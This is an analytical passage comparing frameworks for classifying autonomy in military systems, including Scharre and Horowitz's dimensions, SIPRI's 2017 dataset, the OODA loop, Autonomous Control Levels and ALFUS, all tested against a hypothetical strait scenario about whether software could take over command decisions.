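| Machine | Human's position | Complexity | Decision automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | Out of the loop | Mechanical switch | When to stop heating |
| Mine | Out of the loop | Mechanical switch | When to explode |
| Learning thermostat | Out of the loop | Learns from experience | How warm to keep a house |
| Air-to-air missile | In the loop for choosing the target | Seeker and guidance software | How to reach the target |
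| Harpy | Out of the loop | Seeker much like a homing missile's | Which radar to destroy |

The mine and the toaster are alike in human control and machine complexity, and the mine is dangerous only because of the decision it automates. The thermostat is the only one of these machines that learns, but its task is among the least dangerous.

The air-to-air missile is a complex machine under close human control. A computer identifies aircraft that are too far away to see, and the pilot uses radar data and other signals to decide whether to attack one. Like other fire-and-forget weapons, the missile cannot be recalled, so the pilot is in the loop for choosing the target but not for steering. Describing a human as in or out of the loop therefore means little unless the description specifies which decision it refers to.

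Israel's radar-hunting Harpy has more freedom than a homing missile, though its software is not necessarily better. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with HARM, an American anti-radar missile. The Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours and HARM for about four and a half minutes, so a Harpy crew can launch without knowing of a specific radar, while a HARM launched that way would probably run out of fuel before finding one.

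Scharre and Horowitz call the dimensions independent, which is true in that none of them determines the others. But some combinations are impossible in practice. For example, a very simple machine could not assign frigates.

### Why they reject a single ladder

Scharre and Horowitz object that published levels of autonomy rarely match one another. Ranking machines by level also suggests that a machine that improves in one respect has moved closer to acting alone. A missile with better target recognition is more sophisticated, and one that can dodge air defences performs an extra function by itself, but a person may still choose the targets for both. To avoid this confusion, Scharre and Horowitz suggest replacing the terms "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" weapons with "self-targeted" and "human-targeted" weapons.

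Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, calls "full autonomy" a meaningless term because no system will perform every military task alone. The useful standard is whether a machine has enough autonomy for a particular job. Large surveillance drones such as the Global Hawk already met that standard in 2015, since they could fly themselves while a person made the decisions about the mission. Ground vehicles that had to cross cluttered terrain without communications did not yet have enough autonomy for that job.

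Scharre adds that humans will still choose the mission and set the limits. This is a prediction about how armed forces will behave, and it does not follow from the three dimensions. If software took over decision A in the strait example, it would choose missions for ships and drones.

The dimensions also help explain why official definitions conflict. SIPRI sorted the definitions in use in 2017 into three groups that broadly match the dimensions. The US definition depends on the human's relationship to the weapon, and the ICRC's depends on the tasks the weapon performs. The British definition depended on sophistication and required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The gun in decision E is autonomous under the first two definitions but was not under the British one, because a gun that follows preset rules does not understand anyone's intent.

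### What SIPRI found in 2017

SIPRI adopted Scharre's three dimensions but organised its study around the third, the decision being automated, and called this a "functional approach". It argued that human supervision and machine sophistication can both vary between functions of the same weapon, and that supervision can change during a mission.

Its researchers compiled a dataset of 381 military systems that were in use or under development in twelve countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. Of these, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were unclear. For each system, they recorded which functions it could perform autonomously. Many systems appear in more than one row:

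| Function | Systems | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 277 | Following a preset route, taking off, landing |
| Targeting | 154 | Recognising and tracking tanks, missiles or radars |
| Intelligence | 56 | Detecting mines, intruders or gunfire |
| Interoperability | 55 | Sharing sensor data, moving in formation |
| Health management | 42 | Recharging, detecting faults |

Only 49 of the 154 systems with autonomy in targeting were known to be able to engage a target without direct human involvement, and most of those protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming fire. SIPRI found only four operational loitering weapons that could search for and attack targets on their own, all of them Israeli. In another 50 systems, the software only helped a human operator. A further 31 also had software that helped an operator, but SIPRI could not establish whether they could fire by themselves.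 In the remaining 24, all but one of them known to be unarmed, the software found targets for other weapons or for commanders.

These figures cover only part of the world's arsenals. SIPRI looked for systems with autonomous functions, relied on public sources and left out guided munitions because there were too many to cover. The data are also from April 2017, before the war in Ukraine greatly increased the use of drones.

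The survey supports separating complexity from control. Target recognition software has matched sensor readings to target profiles in much the same way since the 1970s. Some experts consider this too basic to count as autonomy, although it can determine what a weapon hits. Newer software can also choose targets predictably. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a 2026 interview, Horowitz describes a loitering munition that flies to an area and looks for Russian tanks. Its algorithm is trained on a specialised dataset but is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output.

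SIPRI has no category for planning operations or assigning forces, and it counted targeting only at the tactical level. Its closest category is interoperability. In a 2016 US Navy exercise, thirteen uncrewed boats worked together to identify, surround and harass a vessel while one person supervised them. The project behind the exercise also aimed to develop software that would assign craft to follow suspicious ships. A British-funded project planned for a larger drone to find a target and hand it over to a smaller one.

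Machines that assign work to other machines resemble the drones in decision C. SIPRI describes several ways to organise them, such as using a central controller or having the drones vote or bid for tasks. In 2017 every system in the dataset that could cooperate in this way was still in development or demonstration. The deployed systems only exchanged sensor data and target information. The total of 55 for interoperability therefore doesn't show how many machines direct others, because it also includes drones that only share data such as a radar picture.

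SIPRI advised the UN group in Geneva to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of autonomous weapons as a class, and to consider swarms and intelligence as well as targeting. The characterisation the group agreed in 2026 still describes a class of weapon.

### Lundgren and Wood's definition with slots

Lundgren and Wood (2026) think a single definition of autonomous weapon systems cannot serve lawyers, engineers and commanders equally well. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft dated 3 November, they propose a short base definition to which users add details as needed.

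They consider the usual definition of an autonomous weapon too broad. It describes a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human input, which could include a military dog, or a chatbot that chooses social media users and sends them propaganda. The chatbot is a weak example, because the definition covers only weapon systems and most people would not call a chatbot one. Their point about the word "can" is more useful. Read strictly, the definition excludes an autonomous weapon that is temporarily broken, and a regulation should not stop applying because of a fault.

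Lundgren and Wood also reject more demanding definitions. The old British one, which the government has since softened, was so strict that the UK could say it had no autonomous weapons. They mainly criticise a 2022 definition by Taddeo and Blanchard, which requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal. They argue that nobody could lawfully use such a weapon because nobody could test it adequately, so the definition settles the legal debate in advance. This seems overstated, because Taddeo and Blanchard say only that the agent "may" be able to change its own rules, and ordinary guidance software changes its internal state whenever it updates a target's position.

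The schema has two base definitions. An autonomous system is a machine-based system that, once activated and if working properly, can identify and carry out processes without human input at the time. Those processes must serve a broader goal, task or mission that a human has set. An autonomous weapon system is a machine-based weapon system that, under the same conditions, can identify, select and engage targets.

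Users then fill in four main slots: the level of autonomy (including any ability to learn), the functions it applies to, whether the system is designed to be lethal, and whether it targets people or objects. Six more slots cover movement and offensive or defensive use, swarming, explosive or other physical force, electronic warfare, cyber operations and information warfare. Lundgren and Wood allow other slots to be added.

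For decision D, the definition might describe a mobile weapon system that is designed to destroy missile launchers with explosives and has level 7 autonomy in finding, fixing, tracking, targeting and engaging them. If working properly, it can perform these functions without human input at the time. It is an anti-materiel weapon, but it is also lethal by design if the launchers have crews.

The schema has no scale of its own, so the number 7 comes from the ten-level scale. Users have to define each level, so two governments could both write "level 3" and mean different things. The function slot at least requires them to state what the number applies to.

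Decisions A and B do not fit the weapon definition, but the broader one covers both:

| Slot | B: ranking forty targets | A: assigning forces, if software does it |
|---|---|---|
| Base definition | Autonomous system | Autonomous system |
| Level | 4 for each pairing | 5 if an officer approves the order, 7 if the software sends it and then reports |
| Functions | Ranking targets, matching weapons to them | Choosing units, moving them, setting priorities |
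| Target class | Objects on the list | None for the frigate order |
| Lethality and type of force | None directly | None directly |

B qualifies because the software ranks the list without help, even though people decide what to do with the list. A spreadsheet that sorts a column might qualify too. Lundgren and Wood accept a broad base because the slots are supposed to narrow it, but most of their slots describe a weapon, so A and B are described by little more than their level and functions.

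No slot records which of a commander's own forces a decision commits, or which echelon approves it. Lundgren and Wood quote a 2026 paper by Dubber that lists the tactical, operational and strategic levels among the dimensions of military autonomy, but they do not give these levels a slot. Adding one, with an entry such as "two frigates, for three days, on the approval of the theatre headquarters", would clearly distinguish the order in A from the strike in D.

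The base definition is less clear about how much of command a machine can take over. A human must set the broader goal, which could be as narrow as "keep the strait open" or as wide as "win the war". If the goal is to win the war, software could abandon the strait, send the ships elsewhere and still count as an autonomous system carrying out a human's mission.

### The European Defence Agency's taxonomy

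The European Defence Agency, which helps EU countries cooperate on military equipment, also recommends classifying "autonomy as a function". Its outline grades autonomy for specific tasks, for example as supervised, collaborative or fully autonomous, and the right grade may change with the phase of a mission. The drones in C might be fully autonomous while searching but supervised while flying home through civilian air traffic.

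The agency wants armed forces, manufacturers and regulators to share a vocabulary, but the outline does not define the grades. It also suggests sorting systems by mission type, which could separate escort from strike without showing whether a mission involved one boat or a fleet.

### Whether the third dimension reaches command

The three-dimensional framework passes Test 1, which concerns unarmed systems that direct forces, because its third dimension can apply to any decision. Scharre and Horowitz chose to discuss only engagement decisions in detail, though the framework isn't limited to them.

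It only partly passes Test 2. If the same officer must approve both the drone's strike and the software's frigate order, the human has the same role in both, but the decisions have different names: "attack this launcher" and "reassign these frigates". A rule could therefore allow software to make one decision and not the other. However, the names don't rank the decisions by scale. "Reassigning ships" could describe an order to two frigates or to an entire fleet.

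Scharre's contrast between following a route and choosing the destination comes closer to describing command. In the strait, a drone plans its route to a search sector, and something else chooses the sector. But the same contrast recurs at every echelon, since the headquarters that chooses the northern shore as the drones' destination is working out how to reach an objective set by someone more senior. The contrast therefore identifies the higher of two linked decisions without establishing the echelon of either.

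Scharre and Horowitz say that decisions differ in risk, depending on factors that include how far a weapon can roam, whether it targets people, and how much it can destroy. A malfunctioning bomber, for example, can do more damage than a malfunctioning machine gun. These factors are separate from the three dimensions, and they don't include the number of units a machine directs.

*The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) later proposed a classification that does involve scale, dividing autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms and operational systems. The Harpy is a munition, and a drone that chose targets and fired missiles at them would be a platform. An operational system would plan a military operation and direct people or other machines to carry out the attacks, and it might decide whether to attack at all. In 2016 Horowitz knew of no such system, even in research,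 and doubted that armed forces would trust one with basic planning decisions. The worry was that it might take risks in new ways that made sense under its programming but that the people carrying out its orders could not predict.

This classification clearly separates the drone in D from the software that runs the campaign in A. But it fits awkwardly with the essay's own definition of an autonomous weapon, which must select and engage targets, because a planning system might leave engagement to others. It also has no obvious place for C, where the drones act as more than a single platform but do not plan an operation. The single category "operational system" would cover both software that sends a dozen drones to attack the launchers and software that decides whether to fight the war.

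## The observe-orient-decide-act loop as a classification

The observe-orient-decide-act loop, or OODA loop, treats a decision as a repeating cycle of four steps. John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot, developed it from air combat and later applied it to whole armies. Engineers and lawyers have since used its steps to record which parts of a decision a machine performs. According to Marra and McNeil's *Understanding "the Loop"* (2013), debates over whether a human is "in the loop" refer to Boyd's loop.

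### Boyd's four steps

Boyd's starting point was the contest between American F-86 and Soviet-built MiG-15 fighters in the Korean War. He concluded that a pilot who can switch between manoeuvres faster than an opponent will usually win, because the opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed. His briefings, which Air University Press published after his death as Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), extend this idea to other fighting, including Germany's defeat of France in 1940. He called it getting inside the adversary's loop, which has four steps:

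- Observe: take in information, whether by eye, by radar or from reports.
- Orient: work out what the information means.
- Decide: choose what to do.
- Act: do it, which changes what there is to observe.

Boyd thought orientation the most important step because it shapes the other three. He defined it as the "images, views, or impressions of the world" that a person forms from genetic heritage, cultural tradition, previous experience and current events. Two officers watching the strait could therefore interpret the same report of lorries on the shore road differently if decoys had fooled one of them the year before.

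Boyd also equated the loop with command and control, the process by which commanders direct forces. He complained that the US armed forces responded to failures such as the evacuation of Saigon with more sensors, computers and communications. He thought a shared outlook among commanders and subordinates mattered more, because people who understand a situation the same way need fewer explicit orders.

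### Feedback and implicit guidance

The loop usually appears as four arrows in a circle, a diagram Boyd never drew. As late as 1989 he was describing a simple sequence, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an article on a website about his ideas. He sketched his own diagram in 1995 for his last briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*.

In that sketch, feedback runs from decisions and actions to observation. Boyd labelled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test", so acting also shows whether one has understood the situation. Two arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" run directly from orientation, one to observation and one to action. The first means that people look for what they expect to matter. The second skips the decision step, as when an experienced pilot sees a missile and turns without weighing the alternatives.

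Many readers take the loop as advice to go faster. The foreword to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) calls this a misreading, and Frans Osinga's earlier study, *Science, Strategy and War*, also treats it as incomplete. In RUSI's podcast episode *Beyond the OODA Loop*, Osinga explains that Boyd saw war as a contest between two complex systems, in which one side tries to isolate the other and stop it from reacting. Critics reply that the loop adds little outside air combat and is too vague to test. This objection is serious for a theory of how wars are won, but less so for a classification, which only needs steps that different people can apply in the same way.

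Implicit guidance makes the loop's steps harder to apply. A procedure may reserve "decide" for a human who, in practice, never makes a separate decision. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado formally decided to fire, but much of their orientation came from the system they were supposed to check.

### Where a human is needed, and how often

Marra and McNeil classify robots by which steps of the loop need a human and how often. In their example, a robot travelling a mile down a road meets a boulder. A remote-controlled robot needs a human at every step. A more independent one observes and interprets the boulder by itself but stops to ask a human before going around it, and another goes around unless a human objects.

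One way to measure autonomy uses three traits. The first is how often the machine needs human input, and the second is how well it copes with surroundings its designers did not anticipate. Early Tomahawk cruise missiles needed almost no human input after launch, but they could fly only over terrain already mapped in their memory and could not change targets. Measured only by how often a human intervened, they would seem more autonomous than they were.

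The third trait is assertiveness, a machine's freedom to change its plan when it gets stuck. Suppose the robot normally considers only actions with a 90 percent chance of success, and its only way past the boulder is a jump with an 80 percent chance. An unassertive robot calls for help, while an assertive one lowers its threshold and jumps. At the extreme, a machine might change its goal as well as its plan, which is closer to command than anything the robot does on the road.

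Marra and McNeil also point out that a machine goes through the loop dozens or thousands of times in a mission, each time for a different task. The law could therefore let a drone complete any loop that ends in movement through empty space, but require human approval for any loop that ends in a shot. It could also regulate a single step, for instance by making a drone observe longer if its first scan suggests that children are nearby. An Air Force Research Laboratory scale for uncrewed aircraft also treats the four steps separately, as the columns of a table.

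One of their examples, the USS Vincennes disaster, shows how much depends on orientation. They blame the crew's trust in the ship's combat system, which had misidentified an airliner as a fighter. Kahn and colleagues give nearly the opposite account, in which the system was right and the crew overrode it. In both accounts, the error was in identifying the aircraft.

### Orientation and the analysis stage

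Marra and McNeil match Boyd's steps one to one with the four stages of automation. Three of the pairs fit reasonably well:

| Boyd's step | Stage of automation | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Acquiring information | Closely, although Boyd has orientation guide what people look for |
| Orient | Analysing information | Only in part |
| Decide | Choosing an action | Closely, except when orientation leads straight to action |
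| Act | Carrying out the action | Closely, although Boyd also treats action as a test |

Analysis processes data that has already arrived, for example to predict a missile's path. Orientation includes analysis, but also the outlook a person brings to it, which affects what data they consider relevant. If B's software ranks launchers by how many ships they can reach, it has analysed the threat. Judging whether the launchers are the main threat or a distraction from mines is part of orientation, and the software's designers made that judgement when they chose what to rank.

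A system can therefore score high for automated analysis while people do nearly all the orienting. Conversely, a staff that formally makes every decision may come to adopt the assumptions built into the software if they see the strait only through its ranked list.

### Nested loops in the strait

A gunner and a theatre commander both observe, orient, decide and act, so the four steps alone do not distinguish a shot from a campaign. Boyd's briefings offer a way to add scale, because they give every level of command, from "platoon to theater", its own loop. The loops are slower at higher levels, where commanders have more to consider, and the faster loops should work within the larger pattern that the slower ones set.

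The loops connect at two points. An action in the outer loop, such as an order, gives the inner loop its task and limits, and what happens in the inner loop becomes something for the outer loop to observe. In the strait, C and D are both inside A:

| Step | A: assigning forces | C: dividing the search area | D: striking a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Attacks on shipping, positions of forces | Which drones still respond | Heat, shape and movement on the shore |
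| Orient | What the hostile force is trying to do | Which sectors nobody is searching | Whether an object is a launcher |
| Decide | Which units to send, and for what | Who searches which sector | Whether to strike |
| Act | Issue orders | Fly to the new sectors | Strike |
| Likely time per cycle | Hours or days | Minutes | Seconds or minutes |

In this example, a human controls the outer loop and machines complete the inner ones. The commander chose the objective and the forces, and the drones work within those choices. D's drone has authority over an engagement, but no machine can decide to abandon the strait.

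The arrangement can also be reversed. Suppose headquarters software completes loop A, moving the frigates, sending out the drones and giving the launchers priority, while an officer must approve every new search plan in C and every strike in D. This puts a human in the loop for each shot and would satisfy a law requiring human approval of every engagement. But the software has authority over forces. The officer can refuse any strike but cannot send the drones to protect the convoy that has just lost its escorts.

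Nesting also makes it harder to say how often a machine needs a human. A human takes part in every cycle of A. In C, if the drones check their search plan every three minutes and the commander reviews the operation every six hours, a human takes part in only one of every 120 cycles.

Senior commanders who have live video and better data are tempted to leave their own loop and take over tactical decisions. Simonetti and Tripodi, in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, warn that new technology may concentrate command at the political or strategic level. If A's commander begins to pick individual launchers, each strike may have to wait for a busy headquarters. Boyd recommended instead that a superior and a subordinate agree on what to achieve and that the subordinate choose how, with the right to object if the task was not feasible. A classification of machines could usefully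 record whether a machine in an inner loop can report that a task is not feasible, and whether a machine in an outer loop would take that report into account.

The loop passes Test 1, on unarmed systems that direct forces, because its four steps apply to any decision. A single loop fails Test 2 because it can classify the drone's strike and the software's frigate order identically. If the same officer has to approve both, the machine observes, orients and acts in each case, and the human decides. Nested loops pass in part because they place the frigate order outside the strike, but they show only which of two connected decisions sets the terms for the other. An order to move an entire fleet would occupy the same position as one to move two frigates, so the record would still need to include the echelon and the forces committed.

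### Whether AI can orient

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), the strategic studies scholar James Johnson argues that AI cannot orient in Boyd's sense. If he is right, software could gather information and carry out orders, but people would have to do the interpreting in between, especially in the outer loops.

Johnson's argument is partly that machine learning finds patterns in past data, but wars rarely repeat themselves, enemies plant false information, and there is hardly any data on nuclear war. People can infer the likeliest explanation from a few clues and notice when their own thinking has gone wrong. Commanders may also have to make value judgments, such as which interests are worth soldiers' lives or when to seek peace. Johnson thinks an algorithm pursuing a fixed goal cannot capture everything people care about in such choices.

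The argument from evidence is out of date. Johnson was writing about "narrow" AI, such as facial recognition and digital assistants, and described its algorithms as static, pre-defined and isolated from the wider situation. The leading systems are now general-purpose models, which have learned from a huge range of writing, including history and politics, and can read new reports, look for missing information and revise a plan while they work. The legal debate now covers these models too. DiNapoli, for example, begins with large language models and increasingly general-purpose AI. Johnson also accepts that an AI with human-level general intelligence could complete the whole loop without human help, so the claim does not apply to every possible machine.

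Some of the disagreement is about definitions. If orientation requires genetic heritage, software cannot orient, but that does not settle whether software can understand a situation well enough to direct forces.

The military results of 2025 and 2026 that bear on command test this only indirectly. Kahn and colleagues' comparison of targeting cells is strong evidence that the Maven software can take over much of the observing and sorting, but people still interpreted the results. The final design for the Dutch naval boats gave them more freedom to interpret information than to propose actions, roughly the reverse of what one would expect from Johnson's argument, but the trial did not measure whether the boats interpreted an enemy correctly.

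A more direct test would be an exercise in which the enemy changes its aim. In the strait, the hostile force might stop firing at ships and begin laying mines at night, while leaving its launchers in plain view. Software that could orient would give the launchers lower priority and propose sending minesweepers. The organisers could give a human staff the same reports, then compare how long the staff and the software took to change the plan and how often each changed it for no good reason.

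The argument from values is stronger because it does not depend on how capable the software is. Even if a program interpreted the enemy's actions perfectly, someone would still have to decide how many sailors' lives the strait was worth. This is a reason for people to set the objective in A, but software could still do much of the interpreting.

Johnson also doubts that armed forces can contain the effects of AI by restricting it to tactical decisions. In nested loops, an error in one loop can affect decisions in another. Suppose the drones in C mistake covered launchers for lorries and report the northern shore clear. A's commander then sends the frigates back to escort duty because of that report, even though no machine has authority over the frigates.

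## Autonomous Control Levels: from remotely piloted aircraft to self-directing groups

The Autonomous Control Levels grade uncrewed aircraft on a scale built on Boyd's four steps. The scale runs from an aircraft that a pilot flies from the ground to groups of aircraft that organise themselves. The upper levels mostly describe how a group shares out work that a commander has already given it, though they can look like a measure of command because the number of machines affects the grade.

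### Two versions of the scale

The Department of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* traces Autonomous Control Levels to 2000, when a Pentagon initiative on fixed-wing aircraft needed a measure of autonomy. Bruce Clough of the Air Force Research Laboratory published a detailed table of levels 0 to 10 in *Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002). The roadmap printed a chart with ten short labels instead. The department's *UAS Roadmap 2005* repeated the labels and reported that the directors of the armed services' research laboratories had adopted the scale.

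| Level | Clough's name | Roadmap label | What changes at this step in Clough's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remotely piloted vehicle | – | A pilot on the ground flies the aircraft |
| 1 | Execute preplanned mission | Remotely guided | The aircraft follows a plan loaded before take-off |
| 2 | Changeable mission | Real-time health diagnosis | It checks its own condition and can switch to another plan |
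| 3 | Robust response to real-time faults and events | Adapt to failures and flight conditions | It compensates for faults, or goes home if it can no longer do the job |
| 4 | Fault/event adaptive vehicle | Onboard route replan | It works out a new route when something changes |
| 5 | Real-time multi-vehicle coordination | Group coordination | Several aircraft carry out a group plan that someone else made |
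| 6 | Real-time multi-vehicle cooperation | Group tactical replan | The group receives a goal instead of a plan, and coordinates its own routes |
| 7 | Battlespace knowledge | Group tactical goals | The aircraft predict nearby movements and plan their own tasks |
| 8 | Battlespace cognizance | Distributed control | The group receives a broader goal, infers enemy tactics and picks targets of opportunity |
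| 9 | Battlespace swarm cognizance | Group strategic goals | Each aircraft sets its own tactical goal, and nobody supervises |
| 10 | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous swarms | The aircraft need little guidance of any kind |

The same level number can mean different things in the two versions. A "remotely guided" aircraft is at level 1 on the roadmaps but is closer to Clough's level 0. At level 8, Clough describes what the aircraft understand, while the roadmaps describe how the aircraft share control. A supplier that advertises "level 8" therefore needs to say which version it means.

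The 2002 roadmap adds to the confusion with a separate five-level scale for ground-control software, on which a higher number means more human control. At level 1, a user only receives a drone's images second-hand, and at level 5 the user controls the aircraft from take-off to landing.

### Why Clough used Boyd's loop

Clough's table has a column for each step of Boyd's loop. His team was designing software to replace pilots' decisions, so it looked for measures in research on human performance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question* (2014). The team considered the loop an obvious choice for the Air Force.

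As with the four stages of automation, a machine can have a different level in each column, such as 7 for observing and 4 for deciding. Buyers must then either report both numbers or combine them into one.

NASA had the same problem with separate scales for observing, orienting, deciding and acting. According to workshop notes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, managers wanted to say "my vehicle is a 5", and developers resisted. The roadmaps' charts left out the four columns and used the kind of single number managers wanted.

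The separate scales can be more informative. Huang's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)* reproduces one of NASA's, which has eight levels for ranking options and would suit the target list in decision B. At level 5, the computer ranks the options and displays all its results and reasons. At level 7, it displays a shortened list without reasons. The staff might have to approve the list at either level, but they would find it much harder to spot a bad ranking at level 7.

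### Whether the upper levels amount to command

The roadmaps' charts do not show whether a group sets or receives the "group tactical goals" and "group strategic goals" they name. In Clough's table, the group is assigned tactical goals at levels 6 and 7 and strategic goals at levels 8 and 9.

"Strategic" here also describes goals well below the strategic level of war. Clough's example is hunting for Scuds, the mobile ballistic missiles that Iraq fired in 1991. In the strait, the equivalent would be an order to find and destroy the launchers on the northern shore, which is one part of the plan a commander makes in decision A.

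Even at level 10, people still seem to choose the mission. Clough's team defined a fully autonomous aircraft as one that receives goals from humans, turns them into tasks and "has authority to make all decisions", as quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Department of Defense's 2005 roadmap used a grander phrase, "self-actualizing group flight", but it also described future robots as "able to self-actualize to perform a given task", so someone still assigns the task.

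Within the mission, groups at the upper levels have some authority over forces. At level 9, one drone might decide to jam a radar so that the others can pass, while another waits near a fuel depot for launchers to arrive. The drones are assigning units and setting priorities, much as an officer with tactical control does. However, they cannot take frigates away from a convoy or decide that the launchers no longer matter.

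A self-directing group's authority depends on how broad its assigned goal is and what the group includes. Suppose a commander assembles uncrewed boats, aircraft and minehunters and tells them only to keep a strait open. The group would choose which ships to protect and which threats to ignore, so it would make most of decision A. Clough's table could give it the same level 9 as a few drones hunting launchers, because the table does not measure how broad a goal is.

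A scale from the Army Science Board, an advisory body, comes closer than the roadmaps' labels to describing a machine in charge. As Huang reproduces it, level 9 is an autonomous team with an "unmanned leader or mission manager" that directs other machines, and level 10 is an "autonomous conglomerate". The list does not specify who chooses the mission.

### Grading the search and the strike

Decision C, in which twelve drones divide a search area, falls in the middle of the scale. It fits level 6 better than level 5 in both versions because the drones draw the sectors themselves and redraw them after two losses. They would be at level 5 if an officer had drawn the sectors and they only had to fly them without colliding.

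The roadmaps' labels could also put the drones at level 8, "distributed control", which presumably means that no single machine runs the group. If one lead drone assigned the sectors, the group would be at level 6. If the drones bid for sectors instead, it might be at level 8, though the search and the sectors could be the same in both cases. Distributed control prevents the enemy from stopping the group by shooting down its leader, but it does not give the drones anything more to decide.

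Decision D is harder to grade because the drone that strikes a launcher works alone. On the roadmaps, level 4 is the highest whose label describes a single aircraft, and none of the ten labels mentions weapons or targets. A drone that chooses what to destroy would therefore get a lower grade than two unarmed drones flying in formation.

The drone matches different rows in different columns of Clough's table. It belongs at level 4 by the number of aircraft, but its ability to choose targets of opportunity first appears at level 8. Averaging these to level 6 would be misleading, since level 6 is for groups that coordinate their routes and the drone has no other aircraft to coordinate with.

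### ALFUS and its three axes

By 2003, several US agencies, including the Army Science Board, had their own autonomy scales. NIST set up a working group that year to find an approach the whole government could share. People from more than 20 government organisations presented their needs at its first workshop, and Clough later contributed. The group produced Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), which covers robots on land, at sea and in the air.

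Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, explain why independence from humans is not enough. A washing machine needs nobody during a wash cycle, but few people would call it highly autonomous. ALFUS therefore grades a robot on three axes:

- Human independence covers how little the robot relies on people. Measures include how often they intervene, their workload and skill, and how many robots one operator can handle.
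- Mission complexity covers the number of subtasks, the amount of collaboration, the precision and speed the mission requires, and how much the robot has to know.
- Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles and interference with communications.

The environment has its own axis because the same behaviour can be easy in one place and difficult in another. A drone that finds launchers on an empty beach may fail among lorries on a wooded road while the enemy jams its radio. The working group eventually renamed its central idea from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability".

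An evaluator rates the robot on individual measures, such as the share of the mission that its own computers plan. The score for each axis is a weighted average of its ratings. The evaluator could also average the three scores into one number, but Huang and colleagues think this would probably be an oversimplification.

Even one axis is difficult to summarise, and Huang compares three methods of doing so for mission complexity. The "serial" method adds the ratings and scales the total from 0 to 10, which is simple but can hide a serious weakness. The "parallel" method takes the lowest rating, which gives more assurance but can force designers to spend money on abilities they do not need. A hybrid would add the ratings within each of Boyd's four steps and then take the lowest of the four results.

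Some invented ratings for the strait show how much depends on the method:

| Part of mission complexity | C: dividing the search area | D: striking a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Subtasks and decisions | 6 | 6 |
| Organisation and collaboration | 9 | 1 |
| Performance, such as precision | 4 | 9 |
| Awareness and knowledge | 5 | 8 |
| Equal-weight average | 6 | 6 |
| Lowest rating | 4 | 1 |

With equal weights, decisions C and D score as equally complex. If the evaluator counts collaboration twice, C's score rises to 6.6 and D's falls to 5. The lowest-rating method gives D a score of only 1 because the drone works alone, even though it doesn't need partners. An armed force could defend any of these methods, but it would have to publish the method along with the score.

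ALFUS includes something close to command. Huang and colleagues list "authority hierarchy", including authority over plan execution, among the factors that make a mission complex. But it is one of about a dozen factors, and averaging them can hide its effect. A robot with a great deal of authority over others might score no higher than one that has to move very precisely through a narrow tunnel.

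In ALFUS, too, the robot's goals come from outside. The framework defines autonomy as a system's own ability to achieve its goals "as assigned". Level 10 on Huang's summary scale is a "team of teams" that can complete any mission assigned to it with almost no further human involvement.

### Simpler schemes from NASA and the Mitchell Institute

NASA considered the control levels for a programme on high-altitude aircraft that would stay up for days or weeks to track storms, watch wildfires or relay communications. *System Analysis Applied to Autonomy*, by Young, Yetter and Guynn, reports that NASA found the levels "too many and too nuanced" for these missions. Some levels depend on inferring an enemy's tactics, which an aircraft tracking storms does not need to do.

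NASA's replacement has six levels. Each comes with a rough figure for "hands-on time", the share of a pilot's attention that the aircraft needs during a mission:

| Level | Name | Hands-on time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remote controlled | 100% |
| 1 | Simple automation | 80% |
| 2 | Remotely operated | 50% |
| 3 | Highly automated or semi-autonomous | 20% |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | Less than 5% |
| 5 | Collaborative operations | No more than 100% of one operator's time for the whole group |

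Evaluators can measure hands-on time with a stopwatch, which is a big improvement on "battlespace cognizance". But it includes only the pilot's time, not that of people who operate sensors or other payloads. If an officer had to check every target in decision D, that work would probably not count, so the drone could rate as fully autonomous even though a human made every decision to strike.

The scale is also inconsistent at the top, where a higher level can involve more human work, both in total and for each aircraft. Young and colleagues require the aircraft in a level 5 group to be only at level 3 individually. Five such aircraft, each taking 20 percent of an operator's time, would occupy one operator fully, while a single level 4 aircraft would need less than 5 percent.

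The Pentagon's categories of uncrewed aircraft did not address autonomy, and ALFUS was not specifically about aircraft. In *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), the Mitchell Institute, a US think tank on air power, proposed a scheme to combine the two so that the Air Force could reach a shared understanding of uncrewed aircraft that fly in teams with crewed ones.

The scheme separates an aircraft's visible behaviours from the automation that produces them and the underlying technologies. For the aircraft's users, it also separates "core" functions, which keep the aircraft flying and navigating without direct human control, from "mission" functions.

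The Mitchell Institute defines autonomy as the ability to direct oneself "in an adaptive manner", and takes this to imply some machine learning. This definition is stricter than the one the Pentagon uses for weapons. A drone that matched radar signals to a fixed list and attacked the source might not count as autonomous under the Institute's definition, even if it chose its targets freely.

### What recent projects use

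Some recent American work describes autonomy by function and by how software components connect, without giving the whole system a number. In a briefing for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, Singh (2025) divides an autonomous system into sensing, planning, execution and coordination, and also uses Boyd's loop. The briefing lists "fleet-level decisioning and tasking" separately from the control of individual vehicles, a distinction that the single scale of levels does not make clearly.

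A US Navy demonstration with BQM-177A target drones followed a similar division, according to the trade website Defense Tech Insights (2026). It combined vehicle control, autonomy software and mission coordination. The coordination ran through interfaces that follow a government reference architecture, a shared design that lets software from different suppliers work together. War on the Rocks reports that one such architecture, originally for connecting payloads, now extends to autonomy, but that each US service still keeps its own frameworks.

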